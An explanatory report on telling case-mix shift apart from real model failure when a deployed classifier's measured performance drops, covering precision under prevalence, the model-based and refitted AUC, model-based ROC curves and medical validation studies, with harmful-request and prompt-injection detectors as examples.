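# Diagnosing performance drops of deployed classifiers under shift in case mix

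## What can make a deployed classifier's measured performance fall?

A classifier is a program that assigns cases to categories, such as patients with and without a disease, or harmful and harmless requests to an AI system. Its developers test it on labelled cases before release, and it often performs worse in use. Sometimes this happens because the classifier has stopped working as intended, and sometimes because the new cases are harder to tell apart, even though the classifier is as good as before. Medical researchers have written about this problem since the 1970s, and machine-learning researchers have developed related methods more recently.

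Detectors of harmful requests can perform much worse on prompts from sources missing from their training data. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, on 18 public collections of malicious and harmless prompts. On prompts from collections used in training, one probe had an AUC of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is guessing. When Fomin left each collection out of training in turn and tested on it, the AUC was 0.912. Fomin tested on public data rather than live traffic, but OpenAI had the same problem in production. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report that models trained on public datasets performed poorly on OpenAI's traffic, where prompts were usually much longer.

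When a detector's measured performance falls from 0.996 to 0.912 in use, its owner has to decide whether to repair it. The two numbers are not enough to decide, because several quite different events could have caused the drop.

### The basic measures

A classifier gives each case a score, often a number between 0 and 1, and flags the case if the score reaches a threshold. Suppose a detector with a threshold of 0.5 scores nine requests. The four harmful ones get 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the five harmless ones get 0.7, 0.55, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1.

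The true-positive rate is the share of harmful requests that the detector flags, here three of four, or 75%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags, here two of five, or 40%. The operating point is the pair of these rates at the threshold in use. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful, here three of five, or 60%. Medical papers call the true-positive rate sensitivity and precision the positive predictive value, and report specificity, which is one minus the false-positive rate.

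AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is calculated without a threshold. It is the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, with ties counted as half. The nine requests form 20 pairs of one harmful and one harmless request, and the harmful request scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUC is 0.85. Clinical researchers also call AUC the c-statistic or concordance.

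Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a detector gives each of 100 requests a 0.2 probability of being harmful, about 20 of them should be harmful. If only 5 are, its predictions in that range are too high. Predictions can also have the wrong spread, which is measured by the calibration slope. The slope shows how strongly outcomes in new data follow the model's log-odds, which are log(p/(1 − p)) for a predicted probability p. The ideal slope is 1, and a lower slope means that predictions lie too close to 0 and 1. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) cites a model of hospital deaths from Covid-19 whose slope, pooled over 24 groups of patients, was 0.50.

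One of these measures can fall while another stays the same. If all nine scores in the example are halved, every pair keeps its order and the AUC is still 0.85, but no request reaches the threshold, so the true-positive rate is zero. EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery, also kept ranking patients about as well while its predicted risks became less accurate. In data from Great Britain and Ireland that Van Calster and colleagues describe, its average predicted risk rose from 5.6% in 2001 to 7.6% in 2011, while the observed death rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. The AUC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 over the decade, with no systematic decline. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026), a study of scores for harmful prompts, treats ranking, the numerical meaning of the score and the transfer of an old threshold as three things that can fail separately.

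### Precision and rare positives

Precision depends on prevalence, the share of cases that are positive. Writing π for prevalence, TPR for the true-positive rate and FPR for the false-positive rate:

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

A detector's precision can fall simply because harmful requests become rarer. For example, suppose a detector with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% receives 100,000 requests. If 1% are harmful, it catches 900 of the 1,000 harmful requests and wrongly flags 990 of the 99,000 harmless ones, so its precision is 900 out of 1,890, or about 48%. If only 0.1% are harmful, it catches 90 of 100 and wrongly flags 999 of 99,900, so its precision is 90 out of 1,089, or about 8%. The detector is as good at recognising either class as before. Its AUC is also unchanged, because AUC compares one positive with one negative at a time and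 doesn't depend on how many there are of each.

Test sets rarely have the same share of positives as production. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors of hijacked or misbehaving AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by calling software tools). In test sets containing both classes, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples, and no evaluation varied that share. One of their own detectors had an AUC of 0.879, but at an attack rate of 2% its precision was 0.076, or about twelve false alerts for every true one. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a detector of prompt injection (instructions that an attacker plants in text the model will read) had a precision of 0.893 when one prompt in ten was an injection and 0.070 when one in a thousand was. Real categories of harm can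 be rarer than that. Markov and colleagues found self-harm content in 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled.

So a lower precision in production is weak evidence of a fault until somebody has checked how common positives are there.

### Case mix

Prevalence is one part of case mix, which covers the kinds of cases a classifier receives, how often each kind occurs, and how widely their risks vary. Debray, Collins and colleagues (2023) note in *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* that the AUC tends to be lower when a group of patients is more alike on a predictor.

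A change in case mix can lower a classifier's AUC even when its probabilities are exactly right. Suppose such a detector scores 100 requests with a 10% risk of being harmful and 100 with a 90% risk in testing, so 10 of the first group and 90 of the second are harmful. There are 10,000 pairs of a harmful and a harmless request. The harmful one scores higher in 8,100 of them and ties in 1,800, which gives an AUC of 0.90. In production, the detector receives 100 requests with a 40% risk and 100 with a 60% risk. The harmful request now scores higher in 3,600 pairs and ties in 4,800, so the AUC is 0.60. In both settings, half the requests are harmful and calibration is perfect. Retraining the detector on the same information could not fix the drop.

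A change in case mix can also raise measured performance. Debray and colleagues describe a model of recovery from head injury that had an AUC of 0.740 in the trial used to build it and 0.779 in a second trial with similar entry criteria. Much of the improvement came from the second trial's more varied patients.

Statisticians express the distinction by factoring the joint distribution of the classifier's input X and the label Y as P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X). P(X) describes how often each kind of input occurs, and P(Y|X) describes how likely each label is for a given input. The case-mix effect is the part of a performance change that comes from a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. Model failure is the part that remains when performance is compared on similar cases.

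A change in prevalence can alter both P(X) and P(Y|X). If harmful requests become rarer but look the same as before, a request with a given appearance is less likely to be harmful, so P(Y|X) changes too.

### The possible causes

The simplest cause is a change in the cases the classifier receives. A detector may go live in a new country, or its owner may launch a coding product that brings in many security questions. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) lists differences of time and place among the reasons for a change in P(X), along with groups of people under-represented in the training data. The harmless cases that matter most are hard negatives, which closely resemble harmful ones. When Abbasi and colleagues held the attack rate at 2% and changed only the mix of negatives, precision ranged from 0.039 to 0.117.

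The relation between case and label can also change. A phrase once typical of innocent chemistry homework may become part of a template that attackers share. Cai and colleagues mention changes in user behaviour and in unrecorded factors. Using a model can also alter the relation. For example, if doctors treat the patients it marks as high-risk and the treatment works, some of the predicted deaths never happen, and the predictions look too high.

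A classifier's measured accuracy can fall without any change in its scores if the labels change. A company may rewrite its policy, or hire new reviewers who interpret the old policy differently. Markov and colleagues found that annotators given imprecise instructions relied on their own judgement and labelled inconsistently. They also found that the categories in public datasets often did not match OpenAI's. Even experts disagree on well-known tasks. In a study cited by Van Calster and colleagues, seven radiologists looked for pneumonia in 100 chest X-rays and agreed unanimously on 52.

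Changes in the systems around the classifier can also lower its performance. An engineer may load the wrong model version, cut off long inputs or break a data feed. *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers* describes how new diagnosis codes introduced during the coronavirus pandemic harmed models trained on the older codes. It is hard to predict which technical changes will matter. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, a study of hospital data, found a shift when the number of certain blood tests changed, but none when two hospitals moved to a more sensitive version of another test. Van Calster and colleagues point out that even more accurate measurements can make a model perform worse if it was trained on less accurate ones.

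Finally, the drop may be due to chance. At the rate Markov and colleagues observed, a random sample of 100,000 prompts would contain about 40 involving self-harm. If a detector truly catches 90% of such prompts, the rate measured on those 40 would have a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points, so a measured 82% would be weak evidence of a decline. Van Calster and colleagues quote a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller class.

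The measures react to these causes in different ways:

| What has changed | True- and false-positive rates at a fixed threshold | Precision | AUC | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positives are rarer, each class looks as before | Unchanged | Falls | Unchanged | Predictions become too high |
| Cases are harder to tell apart, P(Y\|X) unchanged | Usually worsen | Usually falls | Falls | Holds if probabilities were right for each kind of input |
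| P(Y\|X) has changed | Either direction | Either direction | May fall or hold | Usually breaks |
| Labels follow a new definition or are less consistent | Can move with no change in scores | Can move | Can move | Usually breaks |
| A fault shrinks all scores but keeps their order | Both fall | Either direction | Unchanged | Breaks |
| Chance | Scatter, most in small samples | Scatters | Scatters | Scatters |

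Several of the causes in the table can lower AUC, so a fall in AUC alone is not enough to tell which one is responsible. Clinical researchers therefore compare the observed AUC with a model-based AUC, which is the AUC the model would have on the new cases if its predicted probabilities were correct for them.

### Spectrum bias

A test's sensitivity and specificity can differ between populations because most tests apply a threshold to a continuous quantity, and one population may have more severe disease than another. According to *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance*, Ledley and Lusted, early writers on the mathematics of diagnosis, assumed that both measures depend on the nature of the disease and not on the population tested.

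In 1978 Ransohoff and Feinstein argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that a diagnostic test can look better than it is when a study includes too narrow a range of sick and healthy people. Their examples were the carcinoembryonic antigen and nitro-blue tetrazolium tests, which looked promising at first but then disappointed doctors. Later authors called the problem spectrum bias. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, prefer "spectrum effect" because they see variation between groups of patients as inherent in how tests work.

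Usher-Smith and colleagues illustrate the effect of case mix with an invented test for bacterial infection. In a study that compares clearly infected hospital patients with people attending an orthopaedic clinic, the test's sensitivity and specificity are both 97%. In the general population they are 72% and 92%. If 10% of a doctor's patients have the infection, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection using the study's figures, but 50% using those for the general population. They also cite a real exercise test for heart disease, in which a positive result multiplied the odds of disease by 17.0 among patients with lower blood pressure and by 3.8 among those with higher blood pressure.

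Vergouwe, Moons and Steyerberg (2010) argued in *External validity of risk models* that a model that predicts a probability may perform poorly in a new population because its coefficients are incorrect, which makes the model invalid, or because the case mix is different. They proposed benchmark values to distinguish between the two causes.

### Why the diagnosis matters

An owner who retrains a valid model pays for new labels and engineering time and may gain nothing. In medicine, models have long been rebuilt needlessly. Binuya, Engelhardt and colleagues (2022) count around 60 breast cancer prognosis models, most with the same set of predictors, in *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*. They argue that building another model when an acceptable one exists wastes research resources and useful prior information.

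The opposite mistake is to blame harder traffic when the detector itself is broken. If its true-positive rate has fallen from 90% to 60% on the same kinds of harmful request, it now misses 400 of every 1,000 instead of 100. The right repair also depends on the cause. Cai and colleagues suggest that reweighting the existing training data may be enough when familiar but difficult cases have become more common, whereas a changed relation between case and label may require new labels or new input features. If the cause is a broken data feed, neither approach will fix it.

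## How do clinical researchers calculate the performance a valid model should show?

Researchers calculate the model-based AUC from the model's own predicted probabilities. A small example, worked by hand, shows why they need it.

### Two drops of the same size

Suppose a model sorts 50 cases from the development data into five groups of ten, with predicted risks of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. If these risks are correct, the groups contain 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 positives and 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1 negatives. The 25 positives and 25 negatives form 625 pairs.

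The model ranks a pair correctly if the negative case comes from a lower-risk group than the positive one. The three positives in the 0.3 group outrank the nine negatives in the 0.1 group, the five positives in the 0.5 group outrank the 16 negatives in the two groups below, and so on:

- Pairs ranked correctly: (3 × 9) + (5 × 16) + (7 × 21) + (9 × 24) = 470
- Ties within a group: (1 × 9) + (3 × 7) + (5 × 5) + (7 × 3) + (9 × 1) = 85
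- AUC: (470 + 42.5) / 625 = 0.82

Now suppose the model goes into use somewhere that has no cases from the 0.1 and 0.9 groups. The other three groups contain 3, 5 and 7 positives and 7, 5 and 3 negatives, which form 15 × 15 = 225 pairs:

- Pairs ranked correctly: (5 × 7) + (7 × 12) = 119
- Ties: (3 × 7) + (5 × 5) + (7 × 3) = 67
- AUC: (119 + 33.5) / 225 = 0.678

Every prediction is still correct. The AUC has fallen because the cases that were easiest to rank are gone.

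Suppose instead that all five groups remain and the model makes the same predictions as before, but the true risks have moved towards 0.5. They are now 5/18, 7/18, 9/18, 11/18 and 13/18, or roughly 0.28, 0.39, 0.50, 0.61 and 0.72. With 18 cases in each group there are 5, 7, 9, 11 and 13 positives and 13, 11, 9, 7 and 5 negatives, which form 45 × 45 = 2,025 pairs:

- Pairs ranked correctly: (7 × 13) + (9 × 24) + (11 × 33) + (13 × 40) = 1,190
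- Ties: (5 × 13) + (7 × 11) + (9 × 9) + (11 × 7) + (13 × 5) = 365
- AUC: (1,190 + 182.5) / 2,025 = 0.678

The AUC is exactly the same as with the extreme groups removed, but this time the model has failed. Only 72% of the cases it assigns a 90% risk are positive.

### The model-based AUC

Researchers use the model-based AUC to tell these two situations apart. They calculate it without the real labels, counting each deployment case as p of a positive and 1 − p of a negative, where p is its predicted risk. For example, a case with a predicted risk of 0.7 counts as 0.7 of a positive and 0.3 of a negative.

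When the extreme groups are removed, the ten cases with a predicted risk of 0.3 count as 3 positives and 7 negatives, the ten at 0.5 as 5 and 5, and the ten at 0.7 as 7 and 3. These counts match the actual outcomes, so the model-based AUC equals the observed AUC of 0.678. When the true risks have changed instead, the predictions still range from 0.1 to 0.9 in equal numbers, so the weighted counts have the same proportions as in the development data. The model-based AUC is therefore 0.82, well above the observed 0.678.

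For cases with individual predictions, the general formula is:

model-based AUC = Σ pᵢ(1 − pⱼ)wᵢⱼ / Σ pᵢ(1 − pⱼ)

Both sums run over all ordered pairs of different cases i and j. The weight wᵢⱼ is 1 if pᵢ > pⱼ, ½ if they are equal and 0 if pᵢ < pⱼ. If the predictions are correct, pᵢ(1 − pⱼ) is the probability that case i is positive and case j is negative. The denominator is the expected number of pairs with one positive and one negative, and the numerator is the expected number of these that the model ranks correctly.

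If two cases have predicted risks of 0.8 and 0.4, the probability that only the higher-risk case is positive is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and the probability that only the lower-risk case is positive is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The model-based AUC is 0.48 / 0.56, or 0.86.

The formula never pairs a case with itself, but the group arithmetic above does. With ten cases per group, the formula gives 0.824 instead of 0.82, and the difference disappears as the groups grow.

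This closed form comes from van Klaveren's 2017 thesis, *Heterogeneity in Prediction Research*, which includes work first published with three colleagues in 2016. The formula doesn't use outcomes from the deployment data, so a model's owner can calculate the benchmark before anyone labels the new cases. The owner needs labels only to calculate the observed AUC.

### Splitting the drop

The model-based AUC divides the change in performance into two parts:

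- case-mix effect = development AUC − model-based AUC
- model failure = model-based AUC − observed AUC

The two parts add up to the whole drop.

| What happened in deployment | Development AUC | Model-based AUC | Observed AUC | Case-mix effect | Model failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme groups disappeared | 0.82 | 0.678 | 0.678 | 0.142 | 0 |
| True risks moved towards 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.678 | 0 | 0.142 |

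Van Klaveren's simulations show the same contrast for a logistic regression model, which adds up weighted inputs to get the log-odds of the outcome. The model had one continuous input, such as age, and one yes-or-no input, such as sex. When the data matched the model's assumptions, the observed and model-based AUCs both averaged 0.761. Reducing the standard deviation of the continuous input from 1 to 0.8 lowered both to 0.728. When the standard deviation stayed at 1 but the input's true effect was 0.8 instead of 1, the observed AUC again fell to 0.728, while the model-based AUC stayed at 0.761.

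Either part can be negative. The case-mix effect is negative when the deployment cases are more varied, as they were in the second head-injury trial. Model failure is negative if the inputs predict the outcome more strongly in deployment than the model assumes.

The two parts can also cancel out, so an invalid model may show no drop in AUC. In one simulation in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016) made the deployment cases more varied and the predictor's effect weaker. The median AUC was 0.92 in both data sets, but the median model-based AUC was 0.96. A valid model should have gained about 0.04 because the deployment cases were easier to tell apart, but this model's wrong coefficient offset the whole gain.

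The same simulations included a permutation test based only on the change in a model's AUC. The test shuffles cases between the development and deployment data, builds a new model on the shuffled development set, and measures its AUC on the shuffled deployment set. After 1,000 shuffles, it rejects the hypothesis that the two populations are alike if the real AUC is lower than nearly all the shuffled ones. Nieboer and colleagues found that the test rejected this hypothesis in only 1% to 3% of samples when a more varied case mix masked a wrong coefficient. When the coefficient was right but the cases were less varied, it rejected the hypothesis in 18% to 39% of samples, and more often in larger samples. An owner who updated the model whenever the test rejected the hypothesis would therefore usually have left the faulty model unchanged and sometimes have updated the valid one.

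The subtraction that estimates the case-mix effect assumes that the model's probabilities were correct in the development data. If they were already too extreme there, the model-based AUC in deployment will be too high, and this existing fault will look like one that arose in deployment. Van Klaveren also describes comparing the model-based AUCs of the two data sets, which isolates the expected effect of the different cases because both AUCs depend on the same assumption.

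### Simulating the labels

Vergouwe and colleagues had earlier proposed a way to get the same benchmark by simulation:

1. Take the deployment cases and their predicted risks.
2. For each case, draw a random number between 0 and 1, and label the case positive if the number is below its predicted risk.
3. Calculate the AUC of the predictions against these artificial labels.
4. Repeat the process many times and average the results.

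Nieboer and colleagues advise at least 100 repetitions for each case. Van Klaveren tried 25, 100 and 400, and found that the simulated benchmark approached the closed-form value as the repetitions increased.

The closed form is quicker, but simulation also works for measures other than the AUC. An owner can use the artificial labels to calculate an expected true-positive rate, false-positive rate or precision in the same way.

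Simulation also shows how far the observed AUC could differ from the benchmark by chance. If the predictions are correct, the real labels are like one more random draw, so the observed AUC should fall within the range of the simulated AUCs. That range can be wide. In van Klaveren's simulations with 400 patients, the observed AUC had a standard deviation of 0.030 across samples, compared with 0.0076 for the model-based AUC. In such a sample, an observed AUC of 0.73 against a benchmark of 0.76 would be weak evidence of model failure, because the difference is only one standard deviation.

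### The refitted AUC

Vergouwe and colleagues proposed a second benchmark, the refitted AUC. To calculate it, researchers keep the model's inputs, estimate new coefficients from the deployment data, and measure the refitted model's AUC on those same data. Nieboer and colleagues describe the result as an upper bound on the model's performance in the new population. It shows how well the same inputs could rank the new cases with the best coefficients.

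For example, suppose a model uses two warning signs, A and B. It gives more weight to A, but in the deployment data B has become the stronger sign. The four combinations are equally common:

| Signs present | Predicted risk | True risk in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B only | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| A only | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The model-based AUC is 0.85, but the observed AUC is 0.75 because the model ranks the two middle groups in the wrong order. A logistic regression with new coefficients can reproduce the true risks exactly, so the refitted AUC is 0.85, and re-estimating the model would restore all the lost performance.

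In the five-group example with changed risks, however, refitting the model would correct the probabilities but leave the groups in the same order. Because AUC depends only on order, the refitted AUC would be 0.678, the same as the observed AUC. Nieboer and colleagues note that the two are always equal in their simulations, where the model has a single predictor.

The refitted AUC therefore helps explain a gap between the observed AUC and the model-based AUC. If the observed AUC is well below the refitted AUC, the model is giving its inputs the wrong relative weights. If the refitted AUC is well below the model-based AUC, the inputs separate positives from negatives less well than the model's predictions imply, and new weights will not restore the ranking. The refitted AUC tends to be somewhat too high in small samples, because it is calculated on the same cases used to fit the coefficients.

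### The calibrated model-based AUC

Van Klaveren's calibrated model-based AUC uses the new labels only to fit one correction that applies to every prediction. Researchers fit a logistic regression of the labels on the model's log-odds. This gives an intercept, which shifts all the log-odds up or down, and the calibration slope, which stretches or shrinks them. They convert the adjusted log-odds back into probabilities and apply the model-based formula to those.

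In the five-group example with changed risks, the intercept is 0 and the slope is about 0.45. The adjusted risks are about 0.27, 0.41, 0.50, 0.59 and 0.73, close to the true risks. They give a calibrated model-based AUC of 0.677, almost the same as the observed AUC of 0.678. The ordinary model-based AUC was 0.82, so nearly all of the gap between it and the observed AUC comes from predictions that were too extreme.

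A single slope cannot correct a model that ranks groups in the wrong order. In the example with signs A and B, the calibrated AUC is 0.738 and the observed AUC is 0.75. But the approximation worked well in van Klaveren's simulations. For yes-or-no outcomes, the calibrated and observed AUCs differed by no more than about 0.001 on average, even when the effect of only one of the two inputs had changed.

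If the two figures are this close, an owner with one large data set has little reason to calculate the calibrated version. The calibrated version is more useful when the data come from many small groups, such as hospitals, because an AUC measured within a small group can be extreme by chance. In *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters*, Van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2019) estimated the intercepts and slopes for all the groups together, using a multilevel regression that pulls each group's estimates towards the average.

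They tested the method on 40 simulated hospitals with 200 patients each, where about 15% of patients in a typical hospital had the outcome. The typical error (root mean squared error) was 0.028 for the calibrated AUC and 0.047 for the ordinary observed AUC. But the method made unusual hospitals look more like the others than they were. In the hospital with the lowest true AUC, 0.664, the calibrated estimate was too high by 0.051 on average, and its typical error was slightly larger than that of the ordinary AUC. This matters when searching for the one place where a model has failed. Van Klaveren and colleagues say such an analysis needs at least around ten groups, depending on the setting.

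### The spread of log-odds as a quick check

A simpler way to check for a change in case mix is to compare the standard deviation of the model's log-odds in the two data sets. Cases should be easier to rank when predictions are more spread out. In the five-group example, the standard deviation falls from 1.49 in the development data to 0.69 when the extreme groups are gone, but stays at 1.49 when only the true risks change.

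In *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2014) also recommend comparing the mean of the log-odds. A higher mean indicates more severe cases, or a higher predicted frequency of the outcome. They propose these checks alongside a membership model, which predicts whether a case came from the development or the deployment data.

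The check takes minutes and needs no labels, but it only shows how the predictions have changed. It can't detect model failure or give the size of the expected change in AUC. Nieboer and colleagues warn that the standard deviation may be a poor summary if the log-odds are skewed, and advise plotting the log-odds too.

### The model-based ROC curve

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a classifier's true-positive rate against its false-positive rate at every possible threshold. A perfect classifier's curve passes through the top left corner, while guessing gives the diagonal line. AUC summarises the curve in one number, the area under it. *Model-Based ROC Curve* (Sadatsafavi, Saha-Chaudhuri and Petkau, 2021) extended van Klaveren's benchmark from the area to the whole curve.

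The calculation uses the same partial positives and negatives as the model-based AUC. At a given threshold:

- expected true-positive rate = sum of p over the flagged cases / sum of p over all cases
- expected false-positive rate = sum of (1 − p) over the flagged cases / sum of (1 − p) over all cases

Suppose the five-group model flags cases with a predicted risk of 0.7 or more. With ten cases per group, the flagged cases should include 7 + 9 = 16 of the 25 expected positives and 3 + 1 = 4 of the 25 expected negatives, giving an expected true positive rate of 64% and a false positive rate of 16%. In the data with changed risks, the actual rates are 53% (24 of 45) and 27% (12 of 45). The model's owner can therefore see how the fault affects performance at the threshold in use, as well as the AUC.

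Repeating the calculation at every threshold gives the model-based ROC curve, and the area under it is the model-based AUC. The ordinary and model-based curves use the same cases, so a difference in case mix cannot make them differ. In a large sample, they should coincide if the model is moderately calibrated, meaning that among all cases with the same predicted risk, the share of positives equals that risk. This is a weaker condition than predicting the right risk for every combination of patient characteristics, which Sadatsafavi and colleagues regard as unrealistic in practice.

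They illustrate the curves with a model that has one normally distributed input, X, and predicts a risk of 1/(1 + exp(−X)). The model is correct in the development population, where X has a standard deviation of 1 and the AUC is 0.740. They then apply the model to four deployment populations. The model-based AUCs in the table follow from the spread of the predictions in each population.

| Deployment population | Observed AUC | Model-based AUC | What the curves show |
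|---|---|---|---|
| Same spread of X, same effect on risk | 0.740 | 0.740 | The curves agree and resemble the development curve |
| Half the spread, same effect | 0.641 | 0.641 | Both curves move towards the diagonal and still agree |
| Same spread, half the effect | 0.641 | 0.740 | Only the observed curve moves |
| Half the spread, half the effect | 0.584 | 0.641 | Both curves move, and the observed one moves further |

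Halving both the spread of the cases and the effect lowers the AUC by 0.156. The smaller spread accounts for 0.099 of this drop and the weaker effect for 0.057.

### Testing whether the gap is real

The two curves will differ a little in any finite sample, so Sadatsafavi and colleagues developed a statistical test of calibration. The first part of the test measures the difference between the average predicted risk and the share of cases that are positive. The second measures the total area between the observed and model-based ROC curves, whichever curve is higher.

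Both parts are necessary because each can miss errors that the other detects. In the five-group example with changed risks, the average prediction is 0.5 and half the cases are positive, so the averages agree, but the area between the curves, with their points joined by straight lines, is 0.142. Conversely, if a fault multiplies the odds of every prediction by the same amount, the curves can stay very close while the average prediction is clearly wrong. Sadatsafavi and colleagues prove that a model is moderately calibrated if, in the whole population, the averages are equal and the curves are identical.

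To get a p-value for each part, researchers generate many sets of artificial labels from the predicted risks, as in the simulation version of the benchmark. They calculate both differences for each set and find how often chance alone makes each difference larger than its real value. They then combine the two p-values into a single result using a version of Fisher's method, adjusted because both parts use the same data.

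Sadatsafavi and colleagues tried the test in 45 simulated situations with samples of 100, 250 or 1,000 cases. When the model was calibrated, the test wrongly rejected it about 5% of the time, as intended. The test was generally at least as good as two established tests at detecting errors when the model was miscalibrated. One, the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, sorts cases into groups by predicted risk and compares the predictions with the outcomes in each group, so its result can depend on how the researcher chooses the groups. The other, a likelihood ratio test, checks only the calibration intercept and slope, so it can miss errors that bend the relation between predicted and true risk into an S shape without changing the overall slope. With 1,000 cases, the likelihood ratio test detected one such error 22% of the time, while the new test and the Hosmer-Lemeshow test detected it more than 99% of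 the time.

A small p-value shows that the predictions are wrong somewhere, but not that the error is large enough to matter. With hundreds of thousands of labelled cases, even a trivial error will produce a small p-value. The difference between the model-based and observed AUCs is a better guide to how much ranking performance the model has lost.

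## How much of the drop in real medical studies came from narrower case mix?

Narrower case mix accounted for about half of the drop in the first large study to use the model-based AUC. That study, *Generalizability of Cardiovascular Disease Clinical Prediction Models* (Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues, 2022), tested 104 published models on patients from clinical trials. The share varied by disease, and narrower case mix explained very little of the drop in a smaller set of brain-injury studies.

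### Heart models tested on trial patients

The models came from a registry at Tufts Medical Center. They covered patients with acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or a threatened one), patients with heart failure, and healthy people at risk of cardiovascular disease. The researchers needed trials that had recorded every input a model uses, and they found suitable data for only 104 of 674 candidate models. They tested some models on more than one trial, for a total of 158 validations.

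The researchers had not originally planned to use the model-based AUC as a benchmark. According to the full project report, *Using Different Data Sets to Test How Well Clinical Prediction Models Work*, they showed early results to their advisers in July 2018, and the models were doing surprisingly badly. The advisers asked whether the models were invalid or the patients were different, and the researchers added the benchmark to find out.

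The median AUC fell from 0.76 in the development data to 0.64 in the trials. Gulati and colleagues measure percentage losses from 0.5, the AUC of guessing:

loss = (development AUC − observed AUC) / (development AUC − 0.5)

A fall in AUC from 0.76 to 0.64 is therefore a loss of 0.12 out of the 0.26 above chance (0.5), or 46%. Measured from zero, the same fall would be 16%. Across the 111 validations with a published development AUC, the median loss was 49%.

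| Validations | Development AUC | Model-based AUC | Observed AUC | Median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 158 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 49% |
| 57 in closely related patients | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 30% |
| 101 in distantly related patients | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 55% |
| 28 of acute coronary models | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 24% |
| 14 of acute heart failure models | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 40% |
| 28 of chronic heart failure models | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 55% |

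Subtracting the median AUCs in the table gives a case-mix effect of 0.08, or two thirds of the 0.12 drop, which is more than the "approximately half" that Gulati and colleagues report. Both figures can be correct because the difference between two medians need not equal the median difference, and 47 validations have a model-based AUC but no development AUC.

Clinical experts judged how closely each trial's patients resembled those used to build the model, without knowing the model's development AUC. They called the two groups related if they saw no clinically relevant difference in entry criteria, recruitment setting or patient characteristics. Case mix accounted for about two thirds of the performance loss when the groups were related and about half when they were distantly related.

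The model-based AUC was almost the same in both groups, at 0.69 and 0.68, so patients with and without the outcome were not much harder to tell apart in the distant group. Most of that group's extra loss was model failure. The project report also gives the loss with case mix removed, measured against the model-based AUC. The median was 11% in related patients and 33% in distant ones. The median calibration slope was also lower in the distant group, at 0.59 compared with 0.77.

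### Why trial patients are harder to tell apart

Trial entry criteria usually make the patients more alike than those a hospital sees. The criteria may exclude people who are too ill to take part, or people at such low risk that few would have the outcome. These people are often the easiest for a model to rank.

The researchers tested all 14 acute heart failure models on one trial, EVEREST, which enrolled only patients whose left ventricle pumped out 40% or less of its blood with each beat. Twelve of the models were developed on data from patients without this restriction, and five of the 14 used this percentage as an input. In EVEREST that input varied over only part of its usual range, so it helped less in separating high-risk from low-risk patients. The AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67, and nearly all of that drop was expected, since the model-based AUC was 0.68.

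The acute coronary models also performed almost as well as expected from their predictions, with an observed AUC of 0.70 and a model-based AUC of 0.71. The chronic heart failure models had a median observed AUC of 0.61 and a model-based AUC of 0.68, so only about half of their drop came from case mix.

Although the acute coronary models ranked patients about as well as expected, their predicted risks were wrong by an average of about 40% of the observed outcome rate. Gulati and colleagues also checked whether doctors would make better decisions with each model than by treating everyone or no one. They tested risk thresholds for treatment at half the average risk in the trial, at the average and at twice the average. In 110 of 132 validations, the model did worse than treating everyone or no one at one or more thresholds, although updating the models reduced the harm.

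The finding that case mix explains about half of the loss applies to models tested on trial patients. Gulati and colleagues expected lower AUCs in trials because trial patients vary less. They tested models published by 2015, mostly on older trials, and could seldom test a model on more than one trial. A model's AUC should be higher at a hospital that admits a wider range of patients than the developers studied, so a drop there would need another explanation.

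### Brain-injury studies with similar drops and different causes

Nieboer and colleagues found this situation in data on traumatic brain injury. They built a model on the international part of the Tirilazad drug trial. The model uses a patient's age, movement responses and pupil reactions to predict death within six months. Its AUC was 0.71 in development and ranged from 0.64 to 0.85 in 14 other studies.

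Three of the studies show how different the explanations can be:

| Study | Observed AUC | Model-based AUC | Refitted AUC | Case-mix effect | Model failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLIN | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| HIT II | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.73 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| APOE | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.85 | −0.02 | −0.12 |

The model's observed AUC was similar in SLIN and HIT II. The SLIN patients were more alike than those in the development data, and the model did about as well as it should have. The HIT II patients were more varied, so a valid model should have improved to an AUC of 0.77. New coefficients would have recovered about half of the shortfall.

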